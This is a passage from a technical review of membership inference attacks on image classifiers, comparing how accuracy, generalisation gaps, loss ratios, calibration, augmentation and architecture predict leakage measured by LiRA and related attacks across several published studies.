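Attack accuracy fell with each increase in the penalty. Test accuracy rose at first, because the penalty reduced overfitting, then fell when the penalty became strong enough to stop the model learning useful patterns. The most accurate of the first three models leaked the least, but the more accurate of the last two leaked more.

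### Better accuracy with less leakage

Data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of each image) can improve accuracy and reduce leakage at the same time. Rahmani and colleagues tested random cropping, mirroring, cutout (blanking out part of the image) and CIFAR-Policy, a set of alterations designed for the CIFAR images. The gap column below comes from their two accuracy figures.

| Augmentation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
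|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 23.5 points | 19.56% |
| Cutout | 99.2% | 76.49% | 22.7 points | 9.95% |
| Cutout and mirror | 98.9% | 81.43% | 17.5 points | 4.61% |
| Mirror | 98.75% | 72.59% | 26.2 points | 4.52% |
| CIFAR-Policy | 99.4% | 80.75% | 18.7 points | 2.91% |
| Crop | 95.75% | 84.26% | 11.5 points | 0.73% |
| Crop and cutout | 96.81% | 85.29% | 11.5 points | 0.63% |
| Crop, cutout and mirror | 95.35% | 84.16% | 11.2 points | 0.54% |
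| Crop and mirror | 92.93% | 82.43% | 10.5 points | 0.33% |
| All techniques | 94.94% | 89.15% | 5.8 points | 0.18% |

Using all the techniques together raised test accuracy by 12.6 points and cut the TPR by a factor of about 109, almost to the chance level of 0.1%. Across the ten models, the more accurate ones tended to leak less. The rank correlation with TPR is −0.78 for test accuracy and 0.89 for the gap, which supports Rahmani and colleagues' claim that the gap is the better predictor. But the correlation is 0.90 for training accuracy alone, so we can't tell from these models whether the gap matters more than how fully a model has fitted its training data.

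The main exception is the model trained with mirroring alone. It has the largest gap and the lowest test accuracy, so by either measure it should leak most, yet its TPR is less than a quarter of the TPR without augmentation. Cutout alone halved the TPR, although test accuracy didn't change and the gap shrank by less than a point. One possible reason is that training repeatedly on altered copies makes a model less confident about any exact original, even if it still classifies the original correctly. Each row appears to describe a single model, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

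The table may also exaggerate the benefit of augmentation. Rahmani and colleagues don't state whether they trained the shadow models for these results with the same augmentation as the targets, and a mismatch can weaken LiRA considerably. It is also unclear whether they measured training accuracy on the original images or on the altered ones. Altered images are usually harder to classify, so measuring on them would make the gaps look too small.

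Jebreel and Sánchez found the same pattern with 256 shadow models trained in the same way as the target. Their baseline CIFAR-10 models had 93.6% test accuracy and a TPR of 10.3%. They then added more augmentation, a stronger penalty on large parameters, and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Test accuracy rose slightly, to 94.1%, and the TPR fell to 2.7%. On CIFAR-100, similar changes cut the TPR from 15.8% to 3.1%. They also lowered test accuracy by about one point and training accuracy by 17 points.

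Among the models tested on CIFAR-10, one pre-trained on ImageNet had the best combination of high accuracy and low leakage, with 97.0% test accuracy and an attack TPR of 0.5%. That model also had a different architecture and had learned from over a million additional images, so its low leakage doesn't show what better training on CIFAR-10 alone could achieve.

Rahmani and colleagues point out that augmentation reduced the TPR from the 8.4% reported by Carlini and colleagues to 0.18%. But the model with the 8.4% TPR was also more accurate, at 92% against 89.15%. These two models alone would suggest that more accurate models leak more, the opposite of the trend in the table.

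### Different records or different models?

Rahmani and colleagues suspect that the earlier study reached a different conclusion because its models were trained and tested on different records. Two equally well-trained models could then get different TPRs if one training set contained more unusual images.

The results of Jebreel and Sánchez make this explanation unlikely. They attacked each of their 256 baseline models, which shared a training recipe but were trained on different random halves of CIFAR-10. The TPR averaged 10.27%, with a standard deviation of 0.56 percentage points. For their models based on pre-training, which leaked less, the standard deviation was about a quarter of the average. Both spreads are far smaller than a hundredfold. A random half of CIFAR-10 contains tens of thousands of images, so unusual images are divided fairly evenly between the halves. Different records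 could matter much more if the training sets were small or came from different sources.

The choice of models is a better explanation. In separate tests, Carlini and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable in both of the families they studied. A small convolutional network may be unable to fit all its training images, which would give it low training accuracy, low test accuracy and little leakage. A large Wide ResNet can fit them all and also classifies new images better. Training accuracy, test accuracy and leakage would therefore all rise with model size, much as they do with longer training. Rahmani and colleagues removed this source of variation by using one architecture that can fit the whole training set.

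Carlini and colleagues, like Rahmani and colleagues, found that stronger augmentation made models harder to attack. Attack success still rose with test accuracy across their mixed collection, probably because differences in size and architecture outweighed the effect of augmentation. They didn't publish each model's training accuracy, so this explanation is an inference. One could test it by plotting their models separately for each architecture and size to see whether the trend reverses.

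### When better accuracy comes from memorising

Training accuracy doesn't explain every case. In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) compared two optimisers, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), while keeping the architecture and data fixed. For each dataset and optimiser, they trained 256 models on random halves of the data and averaged LiRA's results over ten splits.

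| Dataset | Test accuracy, SGD | Test accuracy, SAM | TPR at 0.1% FPR, SGD | TPR at 0.1% FPR, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 93.1% | 8.8% | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67.7% | 69.1% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Purchase-100 | 76.5% | 77.4% | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| Texas-100 (hospital stays) | 46.9% | 49.2% | 6.9% | 8.2% |

SAM gave higher test accuracy and more leakage than SGD on all four datasets. Kim and colleagues don't report training accuracy for these models, but image classifiers of this kind can usually fit their training data completely. If both the SAM and SGD models did, the SAM models leaked more despite having smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. The gap on CIFAR-10 could have been larger with SAM only if the SGD model misclassified at least 0.8% of its training examples.

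Kim and colleagues attribute SAM's extra accuracy to memorising unusual but useful images. They sorted the CIFAR-100 test images by how much the model's answer depended on a few individual training images. SAM's advantage came mostly from test images where this dependence was strong, such as a white tiger that the model recognised from a near-duplicate in the training data. SGD did slightly better on typical images. Feldman and Zhang likewise found that removing memorised photographs lowers test accuracy. The comparison between SAM and SGD is not perfectly controlled, because Kim and colleagues calculated the SAM scores themselves but took the SGD scores from an existing public set.

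They also propose a second mechanism and prove it for a linear model that fits its training data exactly. Such a model's outputs on members must match their labels, so the optimiser can change only its outputs on other records. Penalising sharpness makes those outputs less extreme, so fewer non-members receive the high confidence typical of members, and the attack produces fewer false positives. By this argument, SGD models leak less partly because they are overconfident about images they were not trained on.

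The record-by-record study by Yuetian Chen and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite, since fewer records became highly vulnerable at the peak with SAM than with SGD. But they measured how quickly records changed category during training, using only 20 models at each stage. Kim and colleagues measured the total leakage of finished models with many more shadow models, so their results are better evidence about which optimiser makes finished models leak more.

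### Comparisons across datasets

When a collection mixes datasets, the difficulty of each task affects both accuracy and leakage. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, attacked 37 combinations of architecture and dataset, ranging from handwritten digits to CIFAR-100. A straight-line fit to the generalisation gap explained 68% of the variation in LiRA's TPR, compared with 94% for a measure based on the highest losses. They aimed for a training accuracy above 90% in every model, so the models with very large gaps must have had low test accuracy. In a collection like this, less accurate models will generally appear to leak more, partly because they were trained on harder tasks.

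Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on three image datasets. All the models had 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 90% on CIFAR-10, 65% on ImageNet and 60% on CIFAR-100, so the gaps between training and test accuracy were 10, 35 and 40 points. LiRA's AUC rose with the gap, so the most accurate models leaked least on average. At low false-positive rates, however, the CIFAR-10 models were easier to attack than the ImageNet models, despite their smaller gap.

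With a gap of 35 points, even the gap attack reaches a balanced accuracy of 67.5% on ImageNet, but that doesn't guarantee that any attack can identify members with confidence. The datasets also differ in ways that could affect the strict score. The ImageNet models were trained on about half a million images in 1,000 classes, and the CIFAR-10 models on 25,000 images in 10 classes. Carlini and colleagues used 64 shadow models for ImageNet and 256 for CIFAR-10, though they found little benefit from using more than 64 on CIFAR-10. Because of these differences, the reversal can't be attributed to test accuracy alone.

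## Which measurements predict attack success better than accuracy?

The best predictors compare a model's losses on members and non-members. Accuracy ignores the model's confidence, which attacks use. That confidence can keep rising on members even after the model classifies all of them correctly.

Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, changed a model's confidence without lowering its accuracy. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier to 91.78% test accuracy, then mixed each image's class scores with those typical of the predicted class, making the largest adjustments to the images furthest from the typical ones. Test accuracy did not change, but the attacker's membership advantage fell from 15.4 points to 7.7. The generalisation gap was 8.1 points, so the remaining advantage was about what the gap attack achieves using only whether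 each prediction is right or wrong, and the advantage that disappeared had come from the model's confidence.

The generalisation gap doesn't capture this signal either. When Khalil and colleagues doubled the amount of dropout in the same network, the gap shrank only from 8.1 to 7.1 points, while the attack's advantage roughly halved, from 15.4 to 7.5 points.

### The loss ratio

Jebreel and Sánchez propose the loss ratio, mean test loss divided by mean training loss, as a warning sign that developers can compute without running an attack. They tested ten combinations of dataset and training method, running LiRA against each of 256 models and using the others as shadow models.

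The baseline image models used the same mirroring, cropping and cutout as the original LiRA experiments. Jebreel and Sánchez regularised a second group by replacing cutout with rotation, colour changes and CutMix (pasting part of one image into another and mixing the labels), adding 10% dropout and doubling the penalty on large parameters. A third group had similar regularisation but started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet. The traffic signs are photographs in 43 classes.

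| Models | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Loss ratio | LiRA, TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, baseline | 93.63% | 6.3 points | 71.0 | 10.27% |
| CIFAR-10, regularised | 94.09% | 4.7 points | 1.88 | 2.72% |
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained | 97.00% | 1.7 points | 1.36 | 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100, baseline | 69.30% | 27.5 points | 10.2 | 15.79% |
| CIFAR-100, regularised | 68.24% | 11.5 points | 1.50 | 3.10% |
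| CIFAR-100, pre-trained | 83.56% | 9.2 points | 1.84 | 2.37% |
| Traffic signs, baseline | 98.69% | 0.6 points | 1.37 | 0.27% |
| Traffic signs, pre-trained | 98.94% | 0.4 points | 1.01 | 0.11% |
| Purchase-100, baseline | 94.91% | 4.8 points | 1.70 | 4.49% |
| Purchase-100, regularised | 93.18% | 3.5 points | 1.22 | 0.83% |

On CIFAR-10, regularisation lowered the loss ratio almost entirely by raising the training loss, from 0.0032 to 0.1351. Test loss differed by only about a tenth. The regularised models still classified 98.8% of their members correctly, but with lower confidence.

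Jebreel and Sánchez also pre-trained a ResNet-18, the architecture of their baseline CIFAR-10 models, to separate the effect of pre-training from the effect of changing the architecture. This model reached 95.1% test accuracy with a TPR of 0.78%, so most of the improvement over the regularised models didn't depend on the new architecture.

Across 41 configurations, the logarithm of the loss ratio had a correlation of 0.77 with LiRA's TPR and accounted for about 59% of its variation. Jebreel and Sánchez don't report the same figure for the generalisation gap, so this result doesn't show that the ratio is the better predictor. In the ten rows of the table, the gap has a stronger rank correlation with TPR (0.87) than the loss ratio (0.84) or test accuracy (−0.67).

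The loss ratio predicts attack success much better when the dataset and architecture stay the same. Jebreel and Sánchez trained 22 versions of one CIFAR-10 network with different augmentation, dropout and penalties. Fourteen of them had test accuracies between 92.1% and 93.8%, but their TPRs ranged from 1.2% to 8.5%. Among those fourteen, the rank correlation with TPR is 0.95 for the loss ratio and 0.42 for test accuracy.

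Training loss alone would have worked almost as well as the ratio. If we leave out one version that failed to learn, the test losses of these networks differ by less than a factor of two, while their training losses differ by a factor of more than 800. Within one dataset, the ratio therefore mostly measures how closely the model has fitted its members.

### Where the ratio fails

The loss ratio can rank models trained on different datasets in the wrong order. The CIFAR-100 baseline leaks more than the CIFAR-10 baseline, although its ratio is only a seventh as large. Jebreel and Sánchez describe models with ratios below 2 as much less vulnerable, yet LiRA identified 4.5% of members in the Purchase-100 baseline, whose ratio is 1.70. That is 45 times the chance rate, and more than LiRA identified in the regularised CIFAR-10 models, which have a higher ratio.

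The ratio also becomes very large as training loss approaches zero. Two of the 22 CIFAR-10 networks had ratios of 714 and 26, a 27-fold difference, but their TPRs were 8.5% and 5.9%. The first network's training loss was 0.0004, rounded to four decimal places, so its true ratio could be anywhere between about 630 and 820.

At the other extreme, the network with the strongest penalty learned almost nothing and reached a test accuracy of 18.9%, so its ratio was a perfect 1.00 and its TPR was at the chance level. Jebreel and Sánchez therefore advise reading the ratio alongside test loss and accuracy.

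Taking the logarithm keeps the ratio from growing so sharply and, when the model is confident, approximates how far a record moves on LiRA's logit scale. This is because a confident model's loss on a record is approximately $e^{-\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the record's value on that scale. For example, if a record's loss is 0.1 when it is left out of training and 0.01 when it is included, the logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, which is almost exactly the change in $\phi$. The published ratio, however, divides one average loss by another, and a few records with high losses can dominate both averages.

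The ratio also leaves out the spread of each record's scores. *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Ito and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with unlimited shadow models and enough examples per class, LiRA's TPR on a single record at a given FPR depends on how far membership shifts the record's mean score, divided by the spread $\sigma$ of that score. This quotient is the distance $d$ from the earlier bell-curve formula, but the proof also covers scores with other distributions. A given shift is easier to detect when the record's score varies less between retrained models. Mean losses don't directly measure $\sigma$, which may be one reason the ratio works within a dataset but not between datasets.

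### Calibration and uncertainty

A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match reality, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, derived a limit on attack success from calibration and two kinds of uncertainty. They define three quantities for each record:

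- Data uncertainty is $\epsilon_a = 1 - p^*$, where $p^*$ is the true probability of the record's label given its features. More training data can't reduce it.
- Model uncertainty, $\epsilon_e$, measures how much the model's answer varies with the choice of training data.
- The relative calibration error is $\Delta = (\bar p_{\text{in}} - p^*)/p^*$, where $\bar p_{\text{in}}$ is the average probability that models trained on the record give to its label.

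Zhu and colleagues assume that the model's output probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution, a flexible family of distributions over sets of probabilities. If the attacker sees only the probability of the correct label, write $a = (1-\epsilon_a)/\epsilon_e$, $b = \epsilon_a/\epsilon_e$ and $s = \Delta a$. The membership advantage is then at most

$$\sqrt{\,s\,\big[\psi(a+s)-\psi(a)+\psi(b)-\psi(b-s)\big]\,},$$

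where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm.

Suppose a record's label has a true probability of 70%, and models trained on the record give it 77% on average. With $\epsilon_e = 0.1$, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points between models, the limit on the attack's advantage is 55 points. The limit drops to 27 points if the average is 73.5%, and rises to 74 points if the average stays at 77% but $\epsilon_e$ halves. The limit is loose, since the best possible attack in the first case has an advantage of only about 20 points, so it is a better guide to the direction of each effect than to its size.

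Zhu and colleagues use "calibration error" in an unusual sense. They assume that models trained without a given record are right about it on average, so $\Delta$ is the relative rise in confidence caused by training on that record. Developers usually check calibration on test data, but a model can be well calibrated there and still be far too confident about the records it was trained on.

The result also implies that more training data would make attacks easier if $\Delta$ stayed fixed, because more data reduces model uncertainty. In practice, $\Delta$ shrinks as the dataset grows because each record matters less. Tobaben and colleagues found that the attacker's advantage at a fixed FPR falls as a power of the number of training examples.

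Making a model less confident doesn't always protect it from attack either. Label smoothing trains a model to give the correct class slightly less than full probability and to share the remainder equally among the other classes. When Khalil and colleagues applied it to their CIFAR-10 network, the generalisation gap rose only from 12.1 to 13.5 points, but the attacker's advantage rose from 22 to 37 points.

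He, Li and colleagues (2022), in *MEMBERSHIP-DOCTOR*, also found more leakage with label smoothing on almost all of their six image datasets. They attribute this to the model learning to spread the leftover probability evenly for members but less evenly for non-members. An attacker can detect that pattern even though the model is less confident. Label smoothing also keeps the training loss away from zero, so it would probably lower the loss ratio while raising leakage.

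### Comparing whole distributions

Instead of comparing averages, He and colleagues compare the full distributions of the model's outputs on members and non-members. For each record they compute the entropy of the output, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability. They make one histogram of the members' entropies, $P$, and another of the non-members' entropies, $Q$. The Jensen-Shannon distance between the two is

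$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 \sum P\log\frac{P}{M} + \tfrac12 \sum Q\log\frac{Q}{M}}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q).$$

It is 0 when the histograms are identical and 1 (with base-2 logarithms) when they do not overlap. He et al. also compute a version from each record's loss instead of its entropy.

In one CIFAR-10 run, the generalisation gap levelled off at about 30 points from epoch 40, but attack accuracy continued to rise. The Jensen-Shannon distance followed attack accuracy more closely. Over the first 60 epochs, the distance rose from 0.02 to 0.44 and attack accuracy rose from 50% to 78%, and then both levelled off. Averaged over four architectures on CIFAR-10, the entropy distance had a correlation of 0.991 with the success of an attack that uses the model's sorted probabilities, compared with 0.756 for the generalisation gap.

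Across all datasets and architectures, a straight line fits this attack's accuracy well:

$$\text{attack accuracy} \approx 0.416 + 0.716 \times \text{distance}.$$

For one CIFAR-10 model with a distance of 0.492, the line predicts 76.8%, and the attack reached 76.0%. But the line can't be right for models that leak little, because at a distance of 0.02 it predicts 43%, which is worse than guessing.

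Some of this correlation is expected, because the success of an attack that sees only entropies depends on how far apart the two histograms are, which is what the distance measures. Computing the distance is close to running an entropy attack while already knowing which examples are members. Developers do know this, and the method saves them from training shadow models. But He and colleagues measured attack success as average accuracy, trained these models without augmentation and did not include LiRA among their nine attacks, so the correlation may not hold for TPR at a low FPR.

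### Counting the missing high losses

Dodd and colleagues predict LiRA's TPR at 0.1% FPR from the records with the highest losses, which are mostly non-members. Members come from the same population, so just as many of them would have had high losses without training, but training has lowered their losses so that they look like easy records. LiRA can still detect these members because models trained without them have high losses on them. The number of non-members among the highest-loss records is therefore an estimate of how many members LiRA can detect.

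The estimate takes four steps:

1. Compute the model's loss on every member and every test record.
2. Find the loss that only 1 in 1,000 members exceeds.
3. Work out the share of test records above that loss.
4. Multiply this share by a constant fitted on models for which LiRA's TPR is known.

Dodd and colleagues fitted the constant on their mixed collection of image classifiers and tested several other predictors, including RMIA with two shadow models, on the same classifiers. The error in the table is the root-mean-square difference between predicted and actual TPR.

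| Predictor | Variation explained | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test records in the high-loss tail | 94% | 3.6 points |
| RMIA with two shadow models | 91% | 4.6 points |
| AUC of the loss-threshold attack | 80% | 6.8 points |
| Generalisation gap | 68% | 8.6 points |

The tail share gives the best predictions, but its error of 3.6 points exceeds the TPR of the regularised CIFAR-10 models in Jebreel and Sánchez's study. It can separate models that leak badly from those that leak moderately, but its TPR estimates are too rough for well-protected models. The error rose to 6.4 points on a dataset that was not in the fit. Within each dataset, it ranked models reliably (rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.95), so it is best suited to choosing between versions of the same model.

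Dodd and colleagues explain when the method should work by analysing Gaussian process regression, a model that gives both a prediction and its own uncertainty. LiRA's score there includes the term

$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{non}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{mem}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{non}}$ and $\sigma^2_{\text{mem}}$ are the model's uncertainty about a record without and with that record in its training data. The term is large when the model can learn the record's outcome only from the record itself. If the training data contain many near-duplicates, leaving out one copy changes little, the term is close to zero, and non-members have no long tail of high losses to count. In that case the AUC of the loss-threshold attack is the better predictor, as Dodd and colleagues found for GPT-2 language models.

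### Finding the most exposed records

Even an accurate estimate for the whole model does not identify the exposed members, because individual risks can differ widely around the same average. A mean loss gap of 0.05 across 10,000 members could mean that training lowered every member's loss by 0.05, or that it lowered the loss of 100 members by 5 each and did not change the rest.

Khalil and colleagues looked for exposed records in their most accurate CIFAR-10 model. They describe it as not overfitted, but the gap between its 99.85% training accuracy and 91.78% test accuracy suggests some overfitting. They selected the members that a loss threshold flags at a 1% false-positive rate and plotted the network's internal features for each class. The flagged images lay mostly at the edges of their classes. They included a cat behind a red net, a tiny bird in a large blue sky and a close-up of a frog's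 face. Heat maps of the pixels behind each decision often highlighted incidental details, such as people riding on a truck.

This fits the earlier evidence that networks memorise unusual records, but the selection method is weak. Khalil and colleagues used only the target model's loss and did not compare it with the loss from models not trained on the same image, so some flagged images may have had low losses for reasons unrelated to membership.

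In linear regression, one trained model is enough to work out what would have happened without a given record. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* builds on a classical identity:

$$e_{\text{in}} = (1-h)\,e_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $e_{\text{in}}$ is the model's error on a record it trained on, $e_{\text{out}}$ is what that error would have been without training on the record, and $h$ is the record's leverage, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how unusual the record's features are. Two members that both have an error of 2 have the same loss on the trained model, but one can be far more exposed if its leverage is higher. If one has a leverage of 0.5, its error without training would have been 4, so its squared loss fell from 16 to 4. If the other has a leverage of 0.01, its error would have been 2.02, so its loss barely changed.

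The last layer of most neural networks is linear, so the same idea gives an approximate score there with little extra computation. The score was better than training loss or gradient size at identifying the records most vulnerable to shadow-model attacks. It may be too low for an unusual image, because the earlier layers also trained on that image and may have learned to make it look typical by the time it reaches the last layer. Deleting the highest-scoring records does not solve the problem, because other records often become vulnerable in their place.

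Most of these methods use LiRA's results as the ground truth to predict, but LiRA does not detect all leakage. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai et al., 2025) found that LiRA was the best attack on most fine-tuned models, but that a different attack did better on one medical image dataset when there was plenty of training data.

LiRA's list of exposed records also changes from run to run. Jebreel and Sánchez ran the whole procedure twelve times on regularised CIFAR-10 models, changing only the random seeds. At an FPR of 0.001%, LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all twelve. Ranking the images by how far membership shifts their LiRA score was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs, but two runs still shared on average only 330 of their 500 most exposed images. A score that takes little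 compute and perfectly reproduces one run's top 500 would therefore miss about a third of the next run's.

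## How do accuracy differences mislead comparisons between models?

Researchers often compare the privacy of two architectures by training both for the same number of epochs and measuring how well an attack works on each. This can mislead because architectures learn at different speeds. After 100 epochs, one network may have fitted all its members while the other still misclassifies a third of its own, and attacks on any half-trained model tend to be weak. In Rahmani and colleagues' experiments, LiRA identified over a hundred times as many members at the last checkpoint as at the second, a gap that would make one architecture look far more private than the other if the two checkpoints were mistaken for different architectures.

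Comparisons of optimisers and defences can mislead in the same way, since a low learning rate or a strong penalty also slows or limits fitting. Statisticians call the general problem confounding. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, so the two vary together even if neither affects the other. If researchers train a new architecture on a schedule that suits it badly, the comparison measures the effects of both the schedule and the architecture.

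A difference in fit is sometimes an effect of the architecture rather than a confounder. Some networks are too small to fit their training data however long they train. Their lower training accuracy reduces leakage, and a developer who uses such a network gets that benefit. Someone choosing between two finished models should therefore compare their leakage without adjusting for training accuracy. Someone who claims that a design is private in itself has to show that it leaks less than an ordinary network of the same accuracy, because any developer can reduce leakage by accepting a less accurate model.

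### Causal graphs of attack success

Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2022) tried to separate these influences in *Membership Inference Attacks and Generalization*. They began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10, using two types of network in several sizes and the shadow-model attack of Shokri and colleagues. Across all the models, those with larger generalisation gaps were easier to attack. But the models formed two clusters by architecture, and within each cluster a larger gap went with lower attack accuracy.

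Attack accuracy can rise with the gap across a set of models but fall with it within each architecture, a pattern known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose two models of one architecture have gaps of 10 and 20 points and attack accuracies of 60% and 58%, and two models of another have gaps of 40 and 50 points and attack accuracies of 80% and 78%. Neither trend is the effect of the gap itself, because architecture and size influence both the gap and attack accuracy.

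To estimate that effect, Baluta and colleagues compared models of the same size $z$ and averaged over the sizes:

$$\sum_z \Pr(z)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\text{attack} \mid \text{large gap}, z] - \mathbb{E}[\text{attack} \mid \text{small gap}, z]\big).$$

In the raw averages, attack accuracy was 47 points higher at the largest gap in the data (91.4 points) than at the smallest (0.7 points). After the adjustment, it was 30 points higher.

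Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. Increasing the network from 12,704 to 1.33 million parameters raised attack accuracy by 36 points, but by only 8 points with the gap held fixed. The 36 points are the total effect of choosing a larger network, including the effect of the larger gap that results. The 8 points are roughly what size adds at a given gap, provided nothing else influences both the gap and the attack.

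With more than a few factors, it becomes hard to see which ones to adjust for. Baluta and colleagues therefore drew up causal graphs, in which an arrow from one factor to another means that the first affects the second:

1. They trained many networks on 1,000 or 5,000 images each and recorded accuracy, loss, number of parameters, training-set size, the variation in outputs between training sets, and attack accuracy.
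2. They imposed 19 rules from prior knowledge. For example, no arrow may start at attack accuracy, and arrows must run from training and test accuracy to the gap.
3. A search algorithm added, removed or reversed one arrow at a time. It kept whichever change most improved the fit to the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and stopped when no change helped.
4. They repeated the search on resampled data and kept the arrows that recurred often enough.
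5. They used do-calculus, a set of formal rules for deciding what to adjust for, to turn questions of the form "what if this factor changed?" into calculations on the recorded data.

One study tested nine claims from earlier papers, including that the gap between training and test accuracy causes leakage, that larger models leak more, and that attacks depend on how closely the shadow models resemble the target. It tested each claim on models trained with cross-entropy and on models trained with squared error, for 18 tests in all. Nine confirmed the claim, seven refuted it and two were inconclusive. The accuracy gap affected Shokri and colleagues' attack on the cross-entropy models but not on the squared-error models. For the cross-entropy models, the strongest influence on that attack was how much the outputs on non-members varied from one training set to another.

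The graphs predicted attack accuracy well in held-out experiments, with correlations above 0.9, but good predictions don't prove that the arrows are right. For an attack with a single shadow model, the estimated effect of the gap was 0.12 or 0.68, depending on whether the researchers assumed that the distance between the outputs on members and non-members affects the attack directly. Some verdicts are also generous, such as counting an effect of −0.005 as confirmation that model size matters.

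The listed variables don't include the dataset, although the experiments used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The parameter counts suggest that this omission matters. The count of 12,704 is exactly the number of connections in a digit classifier with 784 input pixels, 16 hidden units and 10 outputs, and the largest digit classifier tested has only 203,264. The 36-point effect attributed to size therefore probably comes from comparing a digit classifier with a photograph classifier.

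Comparing models of similar size doesn't solve this problem. Two networks in the same data have 9.84 and 9.88 million parameters, but the smaller has a gap of 10.9 points and an attack accuracy of 56.7%, while the larger has a gap of 91.4 points and an attack accuracy of 88.0%. The larger network's 46,170 extra parameters are exactly what a final layer with 512 inputs would need for 90 more classes, so the smaller network was probably trained on CIFAR-10 and the larger on CIFAR-100.

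### Do smaller networks leak less?

Duddu, Boutet and Shejwalkar (2020) studied networks for small devices in *Towards Privacy Aware Deep Learning for Embedded Systems*. They trained six networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked each with a threshold on its highest class probability. The table adds the gap and the accuracy that the gap attack would reach.

| Network | Memory | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Gap attack | Reported attack |
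|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 5 MB | 88.21% | 81.92% | 6.3 points | 53.1% | 53.07% |
| MobileNetV2 | 14 MB | 97.50% | 87.24% | 10.3 points | 55.1% | 55.57% |
| AlexNet | 240 MB | 97.86% | 80.34% | 17.5 points | 58.8% | 60.40% |
| VGG11 | 507 MB | 99.13% | 86.43% | 12.7 points | 56.4% | 58.04% |
| VGG16 | 528 MB | 99.58% | 88.95% | 10.6 points | 55.3% | 58.70% |
| VGG19 | 549 MB | 99.09% | 88.18% | 10.9 points | 55.5% | 57.85% |

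Duddu and colleagues concluded that lower capacity reduces privacy risk. The attack was 5.6 points less accurate on SqueezeNet than on VGG16. But SqueezeNet misclassified 11.8% of its training examples, compared with 0.4% for VGG16, so the networks differ in fit as well as size. The attack on SqueezeNet did no better than the gap attack would have.

MobileNetV2 and VGG19 make a fairer pair. Their test accuracies are within a point of each other, as are their train-test gaps, although VGG19 takes up 39 times as much memory. The difference in attack accuracy shrinks to 2.3 points. Model size may explain some of that difference, but the pair is not fully matched, because VGG19 also fit its training data more closely.

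AlexNet doesn't fit the capacity explanation. It is less than half the size of any VGG network, but it has the largest gap and leaks the most. Across the six networks, the rank correlation with attack accuracy is 0.49 for memory and 0.83 for the gap. Six networks with one figure each are too few to establish which explanation is right. The VGG16 accuracies also appear in another table under the name VGG13, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

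In the same paper, Duddu and colleagues propose binarising networks by restricting parameters and intermediate outputs to −1 or +1. Binarising VGG13 reduced attack accuracy from 58.70% to 52.65%, but also training accuracy from 99.58% to 79.67% and test accuracy from 88.95% to 74.64%. They then recovered most of the lost accuracy through distillation, in which the binarised network is trained to imitate a full-precision one. With ResNet-50 as the teacher, the binarised network's test accuracy rose to 86.52% and attack accuracy to 54.46%.

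At that point, the binarised network's test accuracy almost equalled that of the full-precision VGG11, on which the attack reached 58.04%. At nearly equal test accuracy, the attack thus scored about 3.6 points lower on the binarised network, compared with 6 points lower in the original comparison. Part of the benefit seems real, though it may come from distillation as much as from binarising.

Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs, are mixed. In one network, binarising lowered test accuracy by only 0.3 points and attack accuracy by only 0.6 points. In another, two ways of binarising gave similar test accuracies (86.90% and 85.68%) and gaps between training and test accuracy of under 2 points, but attack accuracies of 55.45% and 51.05%. Matching models on test accuracy and this gap therefore doesn't guarantee equal leakage.

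Duddu and colleagues found that pruning, or deleting the parameters closest to zero, reduced both accuracy and leakage. When they retrained the pruned networks to restore accuracy, leakage rose above its original level. They suggest this happened because each remaining parameter had to store more information. But retraining also gave the networks extra training on the same members, which could itself have raised leakage.

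### Six architectures, one of them pre-trained

Ding Chen and colleagues compared architectures on CIFAR-100 and published the accuracies needed to check the comparison. The attack columns give balanced accuracy, with thresholds chosen using the true membership labels.

| Architecture | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap | Confidence attack | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer network | 64.06% | 47.82% | 16.2 points | 65.1% | 63.7% |
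| VGG-11 | 99.98% | 61.94% | 38.0 points | 82.0% | 74.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 99.98% | 62.34% | 37.6 points | 81.9% | 74.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 99.99% | 60.88% | 39.1 points | 83.8% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.98% | 61.94% | 38.0 points | 82.2% | 74.5% |
| Swin-T | 98.85% | 85.30% | 13.6 points | 67.8% | 64.1% |

The 4-layer network misclassified more than a third of its training examples. Swin-T, a small transformer for images, started from parameters pre-trained on ImageNet because it performed poorly when trained from scratch, whereas the other five models were not pre-trained. These differences complicate any comparison in which the 4-layer network and Swin-T appear to be the most private designs.

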